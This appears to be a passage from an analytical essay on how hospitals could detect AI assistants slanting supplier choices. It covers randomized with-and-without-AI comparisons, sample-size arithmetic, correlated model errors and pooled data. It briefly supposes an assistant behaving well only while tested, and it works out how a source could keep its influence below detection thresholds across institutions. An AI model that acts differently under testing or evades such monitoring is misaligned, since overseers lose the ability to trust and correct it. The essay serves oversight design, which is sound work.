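Britain's Takeover Code treats investors as "acting in concert" if they cooperate, formally or informally, to gain control of a company. Once their combined shares carry 30% of the votes, they must generally offer to buy out the other shareholders. Because such cooperation is easy to hide, the Code presumes that certain people, such as a company and its directors, are acting together unless they can show otherwise. In the same way, the hospital could treat suppliers with a shared owner, director or bank account as one supplier unless they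 prove they are separate.

These tests don't fit 40 ward managers who use the same AI assistant. The managers have no agreement and no common owner, and they gain nothing from the supplier's success, but the assistant may still push all their choices in one direction.

Under an exception in the American futures rules, a company that partly owns another can avoid combining their positions if the two trade independently. Among other things, they must use separately developed trading systems. By the same reasoning, a hospital could count two managers' decisions as independent only if the managers get their advice from separately developed models.

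The hospital would then total each supplier's gains across all the decisions that one model had shaped. It shouldn't cap the total value of those decisions, because a popular assistant would soon reach the cap and purchasing would stop. To calculate the totals, the hospital has to record which model and version produced each summary. This is hard because two products with different names may run on the same model, and the sellers may not say so.

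Competition authorities have a related problem with pricing software. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords. The department's case relied heavily on the private data landlords had shared through the software. If an AI assistant picked up a slant in training, investigators would find no such exchange of data.

Treating people as one party can also be unfair. The South Coast air-quality board could have counted the 20,000 emails it received as a single submission because they came through one platform. That would have reduced the effect of any forged messages but also discounted residents who sincerely used the platform to object. The board could have avoided this by weighing each distinct argument once, though it would then have learned less about how many people cared.

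### Comparing decisions made with and without AI

A hospital can check whether AI is biasing its purchases toward some suppliers, even if it doesn't know who is behind the bias. It selects some purchases at random and gives the buyers only the original bids, with no AI-written summary, ranking or shortlist. It then compares how often each supplier wins with and without the AI material. Because the purchases are selected at random, a large difference is unlikely to come from the goods or the season.

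The main difficulty is the number of purchases this takes. If a supplier wins a share *p* of *n* purchases, its total typically varies by the standard deviation:

√[*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)]

For 1,000 purchases and a 20% share, the standard deviation is about 12.6, so the 30 extra purchases are about 2.4 standard deviations above the expected total. That looks suspicious if the hospital already doubted the supplier, but it is weaker evidence if the hospital is checking every supplier, because among 40 honest suppliers there is about a 60% chance that at least one will exceed its expected total by two standard deviations. The chance that at least one will exceed it by three is about 5%.

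For a shift of *d* to reach three standard deviations, the hospital needs:

*n* = 9 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*² = 9 × 0.16 / 0.0009 = 1,600 purchases

This assumes that the hospital already knows the supplier's honest share. If it also has to measure that share, using purchases made without AI, luck affects both groups and each needs about 3,200 purchases. At 1,000 purchases a year, the comparison would take more than six years. Even then, the observed difference would fall short of three standard deviations about half the time. A hospital that kept AI out of only a tenth of its purchases would need nearly 18,000 in all.

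Having two buyers judge the same purchase is more efficient. One sees the AI-written summary, the other sees only the bids, and the hospital acts on just one of their choices. Most of the luck cancels out because both buyers face the same offers. Suppose ordinary disagreements favour the supplier in 5% of cases and a rival in another 5%, and the summary adds three percentage points in the supplier's favour. About 1,300 pairs of decisions, or 16 months of purchases, would then be enough to detect that effect. But the hospital has to pay for a second buyer's time on each purchase.

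The hospital can also test the assistant by giving it the same bid many times and changing only the supplier's name. The test takes days instead of years and would reveal a preference for a name, but not a habit of praising some feature that only one supplier's gloves have. An assistant that recognised the test could also behave well only while being tested, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

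These comparisons become weaker if the AI's influence reaches the buyers who are supposed to work without it. A buyer who has read 50 AI-written summaries may remember which supplier always sounded reliable. If this halves the measured difference to 1.5 points, each group needs 12,800 purchases instead of 3,200. Buyers who don't normally work with the assistant would be a better comparison group, if the hospital still has any.

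Hospitals can shorten the wait by combining their figures. Suppose a source raises one supplier's chances by one percentage point at ten hospital groups like this one. Each group makes about ten extra purchases from that supplier, which is less than one standard deviation. Together they make about 100 extra purchases, which is 2.5 times the combined standard deviation of 40.

Sharing data also reduces how much a careful source can take. A group that works alone and knows its base rate won't see a three-standard-deviation signal until the shift reaches about 3.8 points, which would move £1.9 million a year. If ten groups share their counts, the source has to keep the shift below 1.2 points, or £600,000 a year at each group, to avoid the same signal. The source therefore does best to spread its influence across institutions that don't share data.

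### Why several models may be little better than one

If the hospital's managers used ten assistants with independent slants, the typical net effect would fall from 30 purchases to about nine, as in the earlier example. But recent measurements suggest that models' mistakes are far from independent.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training made almost no difference. If slants towards suppliers were as closely correlated, ten assistants would still typically have a net effect of about 27 purchases. This estimate is only rough, because forecasting differs from purchasing and GPT-4o is an old model.

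Averaging several models' answers has the same limitation. By the earlier formula for correlated errors, averaging the answers of three equally accurate models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 reduces the typical error by only 8%, and adding more such models could never reduce it by more than 12%. Averaging the answers of three equally accurate people whose errors had a correlation of 0.2 would reduce their typical error by 32%.

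Choosing better models, or models from different companies, may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models failed, they gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

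However, for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer. A hospital could therefore use several assistants to find disagreements instead of settling them. If one summary mentions a product recall and another doesn't, someone should open the bid. Using 15 assistants would give staff too many bids to open, so two or three would be more practical. Comparing summaries won't reveal a recall that every assistant leaves out.

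The hospital can check how much a second assistant adds by testing both on old bids with known problems. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a suitable measure, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one of them is wrong. If at least one assistant misses a recall in 30 of these bids, and both miss it in 18, the score is 60%. The second assistant would have helped in at most 12 of the 30 cases.

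People who don't rely on the assistant are probably a better source of variety. The Federal Acquisition Regulation also encourages variety among bidders by advising buyers, for many simplified purchases, to consider asking at least three suppliers and, where practicable, to include two they didn't ask last time. This would make it harder for an assistant to keep a strong rival off every shortlist, as long as the assistant doesn't choose those two suppliers itself.

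### Slow drift, mixed harms and shared records

A source can also shift decisions so slowly that each year looks normal. If a supplier's expected share rises by half a point a year, the supplier gains five purchases over the year before, while luck alone typically changes the total by about 18. After six years, the supplier has the same 30 extra purchases. Comparing each year with a fixed starting year would reveal the rise, but prices, products and staff will have changed too. A random comparison handles these changes better because they affect both groups. It still fails if the buyers who work without AI have gradually adopted the AI's preferences.

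Some harms can't simply be added together because they have no common unit. Over a year, a supplier might overcharge the hospital by £40,000, collect 3,000 patient records and leave nurses unable to use anyone else's equipment. The hospital can limit the money and the records separately, but the supplier could then stay just below each limit. Assigning a monetary value to every harm would allow a single total, but it would give the supplier good reason to argue for low values. A yearly review of everything the supplier has done would at least let the same people consider these harms together, and they should see the original records of its actions as well as a summary.

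To keep accurate totals, the hospital also has to log who made each decision, what they read and which model influenced it. A manager could use the same log to identify buyers who work slowly or often disagree with the assistant. Buyers who know this may start following the assistant's advice to stay out of trouble, which would make the slant worse.

Sharing prices between hospitals carries a different risk, because glove prices could rise if suppliers gained access to the shared records. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that concrete companies charged, hoping to encourage competition. Prices rose by 15–20% within a year, probably because each company could see whether its rivals were undercutting it.

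For the pooled test, each hospital can report only how many purchases each supplier won with each model's help and how many it won without any model's help. The test doesn't need prices or buyers' names. Ordinary software can add up these numbers, and the hospitals should avoid asking an AI assistant to write the report on the counts.
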